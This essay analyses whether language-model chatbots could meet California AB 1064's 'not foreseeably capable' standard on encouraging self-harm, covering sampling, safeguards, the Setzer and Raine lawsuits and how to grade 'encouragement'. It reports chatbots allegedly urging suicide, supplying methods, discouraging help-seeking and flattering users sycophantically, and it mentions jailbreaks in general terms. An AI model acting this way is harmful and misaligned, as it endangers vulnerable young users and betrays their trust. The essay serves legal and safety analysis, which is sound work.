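# Whether any language model can meet a legal standard of being incapable of encouraging self-harm

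## How chatbots produce harmful replies, and the deaths that led to new laws

A chatbot is a computer program that carries on a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a statistical model of text that writes a reply one small piece at a time. Some chatbots are general assistants, while others, such as the characters on the app Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional person. Lawmakers use the term "companion chatbot" for one that can sustain a human-like relationship with its user. Definitions vary by statute, and several also cover general assistants.

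In 2025, after two American teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide, California's legislature passed a bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law that followed in 2026 instead requires operators, the people or companies that make a chatbot available to users, to take "reasonable measures". The vetoed wording is an example of an absolute-incapability standard, under which a company may offer a product only if the product cannot do the named harmful thing, no matter how much care the company took. Whether any chatbot could meet such a standard depends largely on how chatbots work.

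### How a language model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters such as a common word, part of a rare one, or a punctuation mark. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described how training works in its analysis of *SB 1119* (2026), a later chatbot bill. The developer feeds a neural network an incomplete sequence of tokens, and the network predicts the next one. When the prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections to reduce the error. The training text for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reportedly ran to about ten trillion words. By the end of training, the predictions are good enough to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it.

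The finished model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a user types "I had an awful day." The model might give 50% to "I'm" as the first token of the reply, 20% to "That" and 10% to "What", and spread the remaining 20% over tens of thousands of others. The software draws one token at random according to those odds, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to get fresh odds for the second token. It carries on until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of any particular reply is therefore a product:

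P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

If the user types the same sentence again, the model may draw different tokens, sometimes from the first word. Each token changes the odds for all the tokens after it, so one unlikely draw near the start can make the rest of the reply quite different.

Operators can make the draws less random by lowering a setting called temperature, T. If the model's raw score for token *i* is *z*ᵢ, the probability of that token is exp(*z*ᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/T) over all tokens *j*, so a low T puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token. Many operators also discard the least likely tokens before each draw. At the extreme, the software always takes the top token, and the same input gives more or less the same reply every time. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the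 problem, because users send different inputs. A new phrasing, or the same question at the end of a different conversation, changes the odds, and nobody can list in advance every conversation a teenager might have.

### What surrounds the model

A commercial chatbot consists of a language model and safeguards, which here means anything that lowers the chance of a harmful reply.

Safety training changes the model itself. After the first round of training, the developer trains the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad replies, which makes a refusal or a supportive answer more likely and a dangerous one less likely. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive, empathic language. The trained model still assigns probabilities to tokens, and it contains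 no list of forbidden sentences that an inspector could check.

A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might set up a persona or specify how to handle talk of suicide. It works the same way as everything else in the conversation, by changing the odds of what comes next, even though it looks like a set of orders. The effect is usually strong, but the prompt doesn't bind the model the way a line of code binds an ordinary program. Character.AI users can do something similar by creating a custom character with a name, a description and a "definition".

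An output filter is a second program that checks the model's text before or while the user sees it. It is typically a classifier, a model that scores text for danger and blocks anything above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold has to balance the risk of missing dangerous replies against the risk of blocking harmless text, such as a student's essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. OpenAI conceded in the same post that its filters had missed material they should have blocked, usually because the classifier had scored it as less severe than it was.

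Two products built on the same model can behave very differently, and a product can become safer or more dangerous when its operator edits a prompt or changes a threshold. Testing the model alone therefore doesn't establish how a product behaves. The quantity that matters for the law is the residual failure rate, the share of conversations of a stated kind in which a reply still encourages self-harm with all the safeguards on. A reply that overlooks signs of risk is also serious, but it is an omission and needs a separate count.

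Some failures happen because a user tries to cause them. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. Jailbreaks are possible because the user's words feed into the same calculation as the operator's, and enough of the right words can outweigh the model's training. Some people find jailbreaks by trial and error, and researchers have written programs that search for them automatically. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail so that the developer can fix the problems they find. If they find none, the system may be robust, or they may have stopped too early.

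### Sycophancy and long conversations

A chatbot can also drift into harmful replies without a jailbreak, by being agreeable, and jailbreaks are not the main worry in the two teenagers' cases. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already believe, even when they are wrong or in danger. It is a by-product of training, because developers train the model toward replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

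The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited work by Stanford computer scientists who compared AI-generated answers with answers crowdsourced from humans. On average, the AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often. After a single exchange with a sycophantic system, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Users also came to trust such systems more, which gives companies little incentive to fix the problem. The study covered conduct in general, so the 49% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots encourage self-harm. But someone who writes that life is pointless is stating a belief, and a system that tends to validate users' beliefs will tend to validate that one too.

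An update can suddenly make a chatbot's replies too flattering. For this reason, OpenAI withdrew part of a 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after releasing it. The California legislature's analysis of *AB 1064* (2025) describes one reply that expressed pride after a user said they had stopped taking medication.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over long ones. In the company's example, a chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

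OpenAI didn't explain the cause in detail, but some of it probably follows from how these systems write. The model computes the odds of each next word from the whole conversation so far, so a few lines of system prompt compete with thousands of lines of intimate talk. A model built to continue text will also tend to continue the tone of its own earlier replies. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of replies. If, for illustration, each reply had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 300 replies would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Real replies aren't independent, but a small risk per reply can still add up to a substantial risk for a heavy user.

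OpenAI has since worked on this. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the system can use in later conversations. In the company's internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and, with the then default model, by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not publish the starting or final rates, so these gains don't show how often the system still gives unsafe responses. The company called the problem a "difficult, long-term challenge".

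### The Setzer and Raine cases

No court has yet decided whether the facts alleged in either case are true.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) on the defendants' motions to dismiss summarizes her allegations, which the court took as true only to rule on those motions. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was still rated as suitable for ages twelve and up. He talked mostly with characters modeled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, and the exchanges became romantic and sexual. Within a couple of months, Garcia alleges, he was addicted. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety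 and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to one of the characters that he could "come home" to her right now. The character's reply urged him to do so, and he died shortly afterward.

The court largely denied the motions in Garcia's suit, but the case never went to trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle it and several similar suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contain no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit.

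Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT, a general assistant. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that he turned to it for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about anxiety and suicide. By April 2025 he was having more than 300 chats a day. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's replies validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family, supplied information about methods and offered help with a farewell note. He died on April 11, 2025.

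Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's safeguards. The Raines allege that the company's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 the company replaced this rule with an instruction to keep the conversation going. They allege that its monitoring tracked their son's decline but never stopped a chat, and that its moderation tool gave a self-harm risk score of 0% to a photograph directly related to his plans, which he uploaded on the day he died. They also allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, over the objections of staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, and relied on single-question tests that could not show how the model behaved in long conversations.

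OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, it argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had misused the product and worked around its safeguards, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The dispute therefore involves foreseeable misuse, meaning use the maker did not intend but should expect. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively.

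Both sides may be right about what the chatbot said, because a system that generates replies probabilistically could well have produced both a hundred referrals to help and the replies that the Raines quote. The Setzer case is similar. The analysis of *AB 1064* reproduces an earlier exchange in which Sewell mentioned killing himself and the character told him not to talk like that. Such good replies are evidence in the company's favor under a rule about reasonable care, but they are irrelevant under an absolute-incapability standard if a single foreseeable reply encouraged self-harm.

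The legislature's analysts soon cited both deaths in explaining the need for AB 1064, and Garcia (2025) testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee that September. The number of lawsuits has also grown. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among a group of ChatGPT product liability cases that now proceed together. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and cite sycophancy as evidence that it set out to build dependency. The families were still pursuing their cases in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

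Those suits concern particular past conversations. AB 1064 would have applied before any conversation took place, and to products with a very large number of users. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. If each of them had one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million contained a failure, there would be about 900 failures every week. That rate might be good by engineering standards, but a statute that requires incapability would still forbid the product if any of those failures were foreseeable with a child. This leaves open whether a product that draws its replies from probabilities could ever satisfy such a law.

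## What "not foreseeably capable" would have required

AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots for children unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of six listed behaviors. AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text that reached the governor. The bill never became law and no court interpreted it, so what it would have required is open to argument. Most of the debate in 2025 was about which products the bill covered, and little of it was about what "foreseeably capable" means.

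### Who and what the bill covered

The bill applied to individuals and public agencies as well as companies, and it defined a child as anyone under 18 living in California. It defined a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship" with the user by doing all three of the following: keeping information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences to personalize the exchange and keep the user engaged, asking emotional questions that go beyond answering the user, and carrying on a continuing dialogue about personal matters.

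The bill excluded customer service bots, tools that businesses use internally, and any system "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. It would have been hard to show that ChatGPT met the "solely" requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted it as something that can "act like a friend".

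The six forbidden behaviors were:

1. encouraging the child toward self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating;
2. giving therapy that no licensed or credentialed professional directly supervises, or discouraging the child from turning to a professional or a suitable adult;
3. encouraging the child to hurt other people or break the law;
4. erotic or sexually explicit exchanges with the child;
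5. putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
6. optimizing for engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the first five.

The bill contained no defense for an operator that had taken reasonable care, except in determining a user's age. Until the end of 2026, an operator would have been responsible only for users it actually knew to be children. From January 1, 2027, it would have been responsible for every child unless it had "reasonably determined" that the user was an adult. The bill offered no similar protection to an operator that made a careful, honest mistake about what its chatbot might say. Because the drafters wrote reasonableness into one subdivision and left it out of the one directly above, a court would probably have taken the omission as deliberate.

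California's attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, plus an injunction and legal fees. The attorney general would not have had to show that a child was harmed or that the chatbot had produced a forbidden reply, because offering a product with the forbidden capability was itself the violation. The bill didn't define what counted as one violation. If each child with access counted as one, a product with 100,000 child users in California would have exposed its operator to $2.5 billion in penalties.

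A child who suffered actual harm as a result of a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, could also have sued for actual and punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. The plaintiff would still have had to prove causation, which OpenAI disputes in the Raine case, but not negligence.

### Four readings of the phrase

People described the bill's standard differently at the time. The Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the analysis senators had before their vote, referred to chatbots that "cannot foreseeably engage" in the listed conduct. The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, wrote in its fact sheet, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, that operators would need "guardrails to protect against harm". The Associated Press story that Newsday (2025) carried left out foreseeability and reported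 that businesses would have to ensure the technology "couldn't" do these things.

The text allows at least four readings, and three hypothetical cases show how they differ. In the first, a teenager asks for a passage about suicide and says it is for a story. In the second, a researcher's program tests thousands of variations until it finds an input that defeats the safeguards but that no child would write. In the third, a child types something innocent and, through a one-in-a-billion run of unlucky random draws, gets a reply that encourages self-harm. In all three cases, the reply is stipulated to count as "encouraging", though that word has its own difficulties.

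The strictest reading is that no possible input, from anyone, may produce the behavior. The word "capable" supports this reading, since a chatbot may be capable of a reply it has never given, just as a car that has never gone above 60 miles an hour may be capable of 100. Under it, all three cases would make the product unlawful. But this reading ignores the word "foreseeably", and courts try to give every word of a statute some effect.

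An ordinary-use reading covers only what a child would foreseeably type when using the product as its maker intended. It excludes the machine-optimized attack but includes the story request, because teenagers write fiction, some of it about suicide. Whether the story is a pretext makes little difference, since the words on the screen may be identical either way.

The one-in-a-billion reply is a harder case, because the input is foreseeable but the output is very rare. The product is unlawful if the operator need only foresee the input, but if it must also foresee the output, the result depends on how many users it has. Suppose a million children each send ten innocent messages a day. That is 3.65 billion messages a year, so the operator should expect three or four such replies annually, even though it can't predict which conversations will produce them. An operator with 10,000 child users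 would expect one about every 27 years. The same chatbot could therefore be unlawful for a large company and lawful for a small one, which is odd for a rule about what a product is capable of.

An expected-misuse reading also covers the things children do to get around safeguards. Tort law often requires manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and the industry's own lobbyists assumed that the same would apply here. In a letter asking for a veto, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), complained that some users will foreseeably try to escape any restrictions. This reading clearly covers the teenager with a made-up story. It does not cover the machine-optimized attack while that attack stays in a laboratory, because no child would write one. But if someone posted the attack on a forum that teenagers read, a child could paste it, and a lawful product could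 become unlawful without any change to the product itself.

On the most lenient reading, the standard requires only that the behavior not be a known tendency of the product, meaning one its maker has seen in testing or incident reports, or would have seen if it had investigated properly. The freak reply and the laboratory attack would then not count against the product. The story request would count only if evidence showed that fictional framing regularly gets past this chatbot's safeguards.

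The bill's text gives some support for reading "capable of" as "prone to". The legislature's findings, at the head of the bill, refer to chatbots that "lack adequate safety protections", and protections can be adequate without being perfect. The sixth forbidden behavior also supports this reading. It concerns engagement features that override the chatbot's "required safety guardrails", and it would add almost nothing if a lawful chatbot had to be wholly incapable of the first five behaviors. Still, "capable of" is a strange way to write "prone to", since people are capable of many things they have no tendency to do.

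| Reading | Request framed as a story | Machine-optimized attack | One-in-a-billion reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible input | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Ordinary use by a child | Unlawful | Lawful | Unclear; may depend on number of users |
| Expected misuse included | Unlawful | Lawful unless children can get hold of it | Unclear; may depend on number of users |
| No known tendency | Unlawful if evidence shows a pattern | Lawful | Lawful |

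The expected-misuse reading probably fits the wording best, because it keeps the usual meaning of "capable" while still letting "foreseeably" exclude some cases. But a court could reasonably have chosen the lenient reading, especially if the alternative would have removed a whole class of products from the market.

### How much "foreseeably" softens the rule

The legislature could have written just "not capable", so adding "foreseeably" suggests that it meant the word as a real limit. In other areas of law, foreseeability usually confines responsibility to harms a person could have anticipated, and there is no obvious reason it should do the opposite here.

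Chatbot makers can foresee these harms. Each published failure warns a chatbot's maker that similar failures may follow, and it warns other makers too, because the leading chatbots share a basic design. By September 2025 the warnings included two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The legislature also found, in the bill itself, that unlimited conversation degrades safeguards and that industry statements confirm this. An operator that allowed unlimited conversation could hardly have argued in a California court that the problem was unforeseeable. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, argued in the group's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) that the industry was "well aware" of serious and even deadly risks. He was arguing for the bill, but that awareness also suggests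 that hardly any chatbot could have complied with it.

Turner Loesel, an analyst at a Florida think tank, took this further in *California's Chatbot Law is a Technical Fantasy* (2025), arguing that the bill demanded certainty from a probabilistic technology and that any bad reply would become "retroactive proof" that the developer should have foreseen it. This is overstated, because a failure of a truly new kind proves that the chatbot was capable of it but not that anyone could have foreseen it, and courts are used to separating foresight from hindsight. Loesel also criticized the bill for covering unhealthy emotional attachments. The Senate Judiciary Committee had described such a provision in July, but the final text did not include it. A narrower version of Loesel's argument is still serious, because after the first failure of a given kind, the next one is foreseeable.

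Supporters of a softer reading can reply that foreseeability depends on how specific the prediction has to be. Although it is common knowledge that chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm, the maker of a particular chatbot, with particular safeguards, can't necessarily foresee that its own will. If the general knowledge were enough, "foreseeably" would exclude almost nothing, so a court that wanted the word to matter would have to ask for evidence about the product itself or a closely related one.

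The bill set no level of specificity, but it described the forbidden behavior in general terms, without reference to the kind of conversation that leads to it, which favors the harsher view. For an open-ended chatbot built on current technology, "foreseeably" would probably have excluded little besides exotic attacks.

### The case for a flat rule

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted companion chatbots for children to be "safe by design", as Lima-Strong reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (2025). Supporters argued mostly on moral and practical grounds, but the legal reasoning behind a flat rule isn't hard to reconstruct.

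The legislature found that the harms were a direct result of companies' design choices. A company decides whether its chatbot has a persona, remembers past conversations or can talk all night, and a 14-year-old can't inspect any of this. Supporters concluded that the company, because it controls the risk, should show that the product is safe before children use it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, backed the bill so that children "are not treated as test subjects" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*).

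A flat rule also spares families from having to prove negligence, which can require evidence about a company's internal decisions, such as those alleged in the Raines' complaint against OpenAI. Families rarely have such information when they file suit. Under AB 1064, the child's own conversations would have been strong evidence that the chatbot was capable of the behavior, and families would not have had to prove how well the company ran its safety program.

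The deterrence argument is weaker than it looks because, under the strictest reading, an operator that cut its failures from one conversation in a thousand to one in a million would have been just as unlawful as before. The penalties were large and the attorney general could have acted before anyone was hurt, which would certainly have gotten companies' attention. But the civil penalty would have encouraged them to withdraw the product rather than improve it. Private lawsuits would have given them some incentive to improve it, since only a child who suffered actual harm could sue, and a safer chatbot harms fewer children.

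The final text kept a flat prohibition but no process for weighing degrees of risk, partly because of cost. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in April 2025 would have set up a board to sort AI products by risk, weighing the likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm against the expected benefits. That version already prohibited companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain things. According to the sponsor's fact sheet, the original bill also required risk assessments and audits, and dropping these and the board cut the projected cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands.

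### The industry's objections and the veto

The bill passed by 60 votes to 8 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate. CCIA led the opposition, which included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. Josh Tosney, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, set out the coalition's arguments in *Governor's Veto* (2025), the final analysis of the bill. The coalition mainly argued that a general-purpose AI model could not comply "without completely banning all users under the age of 18", and that a ban would deprive California students of their tutors, translators and language-learning tools.

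The coalition's best examples concerned the wording of the forbidden behaviors. A chatbot that gives ordinary weight-loss tips might encourage disordered eating in a user with an undisclosed eating disorder. A bluntly factual reply would be cruel to a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, or to a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. The last two examples show that the fifth behavior, validation at the expense of accuracy, was badly drafted, but they have no bearing on whether a chatbot can avoid encouraging self-harm.

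Other parts of the industry's case were weaker. CCIA warned in its veto letter that the bill might cover a technical support bot because the bot's developer "intended" anyone to be able to use it. That intent test came from an earlier version of the bill. The final text did not include it, and it excluded systems made solely for technical assistance. CCIA also put the state's worst-case loss at $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue. That figure assumes California would miss out on the main economic gains from AI, which is an unlikely result of a rule about companion chatbots for minors.

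Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely and that the state can't prepare them by keeping them away from it. He pointed to SB 243, a narrower law he had just signed that requires protocols for handling suicidal talk, and promised to work on another bill the following year. In his veto message, he didn't identify which words might have caused a ban or discuss "foreseeably".

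The digital rights group Public Knowledge agreed with the industry, in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, that the bill could unjustly restrict young people's free expression. Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that the governor had sided with the technology companies.

### Whether the bill amounted to a ban

The text would amount to a ban on minors' use of general-purpose AI only if it counted ordinary assistants as companion chatbots and no companion chatbot could meet the standard.

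The industry overstated how many chatbots the definition would cover. CCIA (2025) wrote in August that the bill might cover "effectively all chatbots", and it repeated the phrase in September, after the legislature had narrowed the definition. In the September letter, CCIA conceded that a chatbot "explicitly configured to retain no context" would fall outside the definition. It evidently thought this exception useless, since a chatbot that forgets the previous message can't hold a conversation. But the definition refers to earlier interactions or sessions and to personalization, which more naturally describes memory that lasts from one conversation to the next.

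An operator can turn that kind of memory off, and this is one of the few things about a chatbot that it can guarantee, because conventional software stores the notes and feeds them back to the model. OpenAI already lets parents disable memory on teenagers' accounts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would probably have let a 15-year-old use a version of ChatGPT without memory, which could still explain algebra or translate a letter.

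The industry's argument was stronger for chatbots with memory on. Tosney wrote that the definition "embraces general-purpose chatbots" that simulate lasting relationships, and gave the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used as an example. It is less clear whether the definition covers tutors. Loesel imagined a math tutor that remembers a student's trouble with algebra and asks whether they feel confident about a coming test, but such a tutor may not simulate a humanlike relationship. The trade group NetChoice (2026) made the same complaint about a Michigan bill with the same name and three-part definition.

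If no possible input may produce the behavior, the bill was a ban on offering minors any companion chatbot that fit its definition, whatever safeguards the chatbot had. The ordinary-use and expected-misuse readings come close to the same result if even very rare failures count. Under the known-tendency reading, a chatbot with a good record on self-harm could have met the first item on the list but still been unlawful under the fifth, which covers flattering users, because sycophancy is a well-documented tendency of current models.

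The governor's worry was therefore reasonable for companion apps and for assistants that remember their users, but exaggerated for conversational AI in general. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, had openly acknowledged part of this in June 2025, when it announced that the bill, then in an earlier form, "would ban AI companions for minors" (Common Sense Media, 2025).

Companies might still have withdrawn more than the text required. With $25,000 at stake per violation and no settled meaning for the key phrase, a cautious legal department could well have blocked minors altogether. The evidence that companies behave this way is mixed. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 without any such statute, but, as Public Knowledge noted, it still let them use the platform to make stories and videos. New York has since adopted its own list of prohibitions, and Levy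 (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state will forbid a dozen "unsafe" companion features for minors from January 1, 2027. The law's effects should give a better idea of whether companies redesign their chatbots or block minors.

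## What counts as encouraging self-harm

AB 1064's prohibition depended on the verb "encourage" as much as on "foreseeably capable". A chatbot may break the rule very rarely if the verb covers only replies that urge a child to act, but much more often if it covers any reply that could make self-harm more likely. Trade groups that opposed the bill argued that deciding whether a reply encourages disordered eating is "highly subjective and context dependent", according to the final analysis of *AB 1064*. They had an obvious interest in that argument, but studies in which clinicians graded chatbot replies partly support it.

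### What criminal law means by encouragement

In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime to do something "capable of encouraging or assisting" another person's suicide or attempted suicide, intending to encourage or assist it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The offence applies even if nobody dies or attempts suicide, and even if the offender doesn't know who the other person is. Threats and pressure count, as does a course of conduct, which presumably lets prosecutors rely on a long series of messages taken together.

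In the English offense, "capable" refers to whether a particular act could encourage someone, whereas in California's AB 1064 it referred to whether a product could ever perform such an act.

The English offense is narrow mainly because it requires intent. The Crown Prosecution Service explains in its *Policy for Prosecutors in Respect of Cases of Encouraging or Assisting Suicide* (2010) that someone who runs a website promoting suicide may be guilty if they intend one or more readers to attempt it, while someone who only explains the law on assisted suicide is not guilty. Minor or reluctant encouragement still meets the definition, although prosecution is less likely.

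People disagree about whether a language model can intend anything, but British online safety law doesn't depend on the answer. The *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) from Ofcom, the communications regulator, says bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences". Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, *Providers' judgements about the status of content*, an online service deciding whether a bot's output is illegal must consider the mental state of whoever controls the bot, or may be assumed to control it. This works for a program that posts spam on its owner's behalf, but works badly for a chatbot whose operator doesn't know what it will write next and almost certainly doesn't want its users to die. A reply that plainly urges suicide might therefore not amount to the offense unless someone had set the chatbot up to produce it.

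AB 1064 had no intent requirement, and Ofcom doesn't require intent either when the aim is to protect children. Under its *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), written for social media and search services, content encourages suicide if it could persuade others to consider it or make them more likely to consider or attempt it. This includes content that glamorizes or normalizes suicide.

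Without an intent requirement, a grader can judge a reply by what it expresses or by what it might cause. Under a narrow definition based on what it expresses, a reply encourages self-harm if a reasonable reader of the whole conversation would take it to urge the user toward self-harm or suicide, approve of either, or recommend either as an answer to the user's problems. A broad definition, close to Ofcom's, covers any reply that could make self-harm more likely or seem more acceptable.

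### Five things that are not the same as encouragement

A chatbot can give information about suicide without encouraging it. Ofcom does not object to statistics, descriptions of warning signs or advice on where to get help, and it has a separate category for content that describes a method in enough detail to copy. English criminal law can cover such instructions under the word "assisting". AB 1064's list included only "encouraging", so on a literal reading a chatbot could have described a method to a suicidal child in a neutral tone without breaking the first prohibition. A court would probably have resisted that reading, because the legislature's analysts cited the advice on methods that ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine, and because answering a question about methods from someone who has just announced a plan looks a lot like approval.

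Validating despair is harder to classify. It is good practice to tell a user that their pain makes sense, but not to agree that their life will never improve. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test built on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, includes a sample grading criterion that makes this distinction by requiring the reply to acknowledge emotional pain "without endorsing hopelessness as fact". A reply that endorses hopelessness falls outside the narrow definition, because it describes the user's life without recommending anything. AB 1064 may have been broader, because it covered encouraging "suicidal ideation", a state of mind that a reply can deepen without proposing any act.

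The bill listed discouraging a child from seeking help separately, which suggests the legislature saw it as a different wrong. A chatbot can tell a child not to confide in a parent about bullying when suicide has never come up. If one reply urges suicide and tells the child to keep it secret, a grader should record two failures.

A chatbot can also fail to notice risk. Suppose a teenager mentions giving away all their favorite things, and the chatbot cheerfully suggests a charity that will collect them. This is an omission, since the chatbot has expressed nothing in favor of self-harm, and the remedy is better detection rather than more restraint. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test that uses simulated conversations with adolescents, scores harmful assistance separately from missed or delayed responses. It applies 22 criteria instead of giving each conversation a single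 pass or fail.

Fiction can depict suicide without recommending it, though calling something fiction doesn't make it harmless. Ofcom warns that stories, songs and poems may romanticize suicide, and it makes no exception for artistic form. A story about a family's grief is different from one that presents death as a beautiful solution to the heroine's problems. Role-play makes the distinction harder to draw, because the fictional character is talking to the user.

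### Hard cases

Sewell Setzer's alleged last exchange shows why the narrow definition has to take in the whole conversation. The character's reply urging him to "come home" is affectionate when read alone, and a grader who saw only that message would probably pass it. But he had earlier talked to the character about killing himself and suggested that they could die together. A reader who knew that could reasonably take "come home" as an invitation to die.

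The meaning of a sentence can also depend on who hears it. Ofcom does not count as encouragement a post expressing the belief that someone who died by suicide is in a better place. A chatbot could console a grieving child by saying this, but it would come close to recommending suicide if it said the same thing to a child who had just asked whether dying would bring relief.

A chatbot can express approval of suicide without urging it. If a user announces a decision to die and the chatbot answers that it respects the decision, the reply should still count as encouragement under the narrow definition, since respect for the decision is a form of approval. The CPS's treatment of reluctant encouragement supports this reading.

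The industry coalition's example of weight-loss tips is more difficult. In it, a chatbot suggests more vegetables and fewer sugary drinks to a teenager who has an eating disorder but hasn't mentioned it. The coalition argued that the operator would be liable. Yet nobody intended to encourage disordered eating, and a reasonable reader would see ordinary health advice, so the reply is a failure only if the test is its effect on this particular user. Under that test, the same reply could be lawful for one girl and unlawful for another with nothing in their conversations to distinguish them, and the only reliable safeguard would be to stop discussing diet with minors.

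The bill's wording did not require that result. It prohibited encouraging a child to engage in disordered eating, which most naturally means that the disordered eating itself must be encouraged. The word "foreseeably" gives the coalition some support, since an operator with a million teenage users knows that some of them have eating disorders. But good advice sometimes reaching a vulnerable reader, which the operator can foresee, is not the same as encouragement.

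A reply that cheers the girl on would be a failure under the narrow definition too if the chatbot had the relevant information. She might have described her disorder last week, and the system might have stored a note of it, or she might be asking how to get through the day eating almost nothing. The bill defined companion chatbots as ones that remember their users, so their operators could plead ignorance less often than the coalition implied.

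### One set of conversations, two failure rates

A hypothetical test consists of 1,000 conversations in which a simulated teenager is in distress. A grader classifies each conversation by the most serious problem in the chatbot's replies. All the numbers are invented.

| Most serious problem | Conversations | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges, approves of or recommends self-harm | 2 | Failure | Failure |
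| Describes a method neutrally to a user who has stated a plan | 4 | Not counted | Failure |
| Agrees that the user's situation is hopeless | 9 | Not counted | Failure |
| Discourages the user from telling anyone | 3 | Not counted | Failure |
| Writes a story that romanticizes suicide | 6 | Not counted | Failure |
| Misses a sign of risk | 60 | Omission | Omission |
| None of these | 916 | No failure | No failure |
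| **Failure rate** | | **0.2%** | **2.4%** |

The broad rate is twelve times the narrow one, although both come from the same chatbot responses. If a regulator allowed one failure in 100 conversations, this product would pass under the narrow definition and fail under the broad one. A tester who also counted omissions would report 8.4%. None of these rates includes harm that depends on facts nobody disclosed, as in the diet case, because a grader can't see it.

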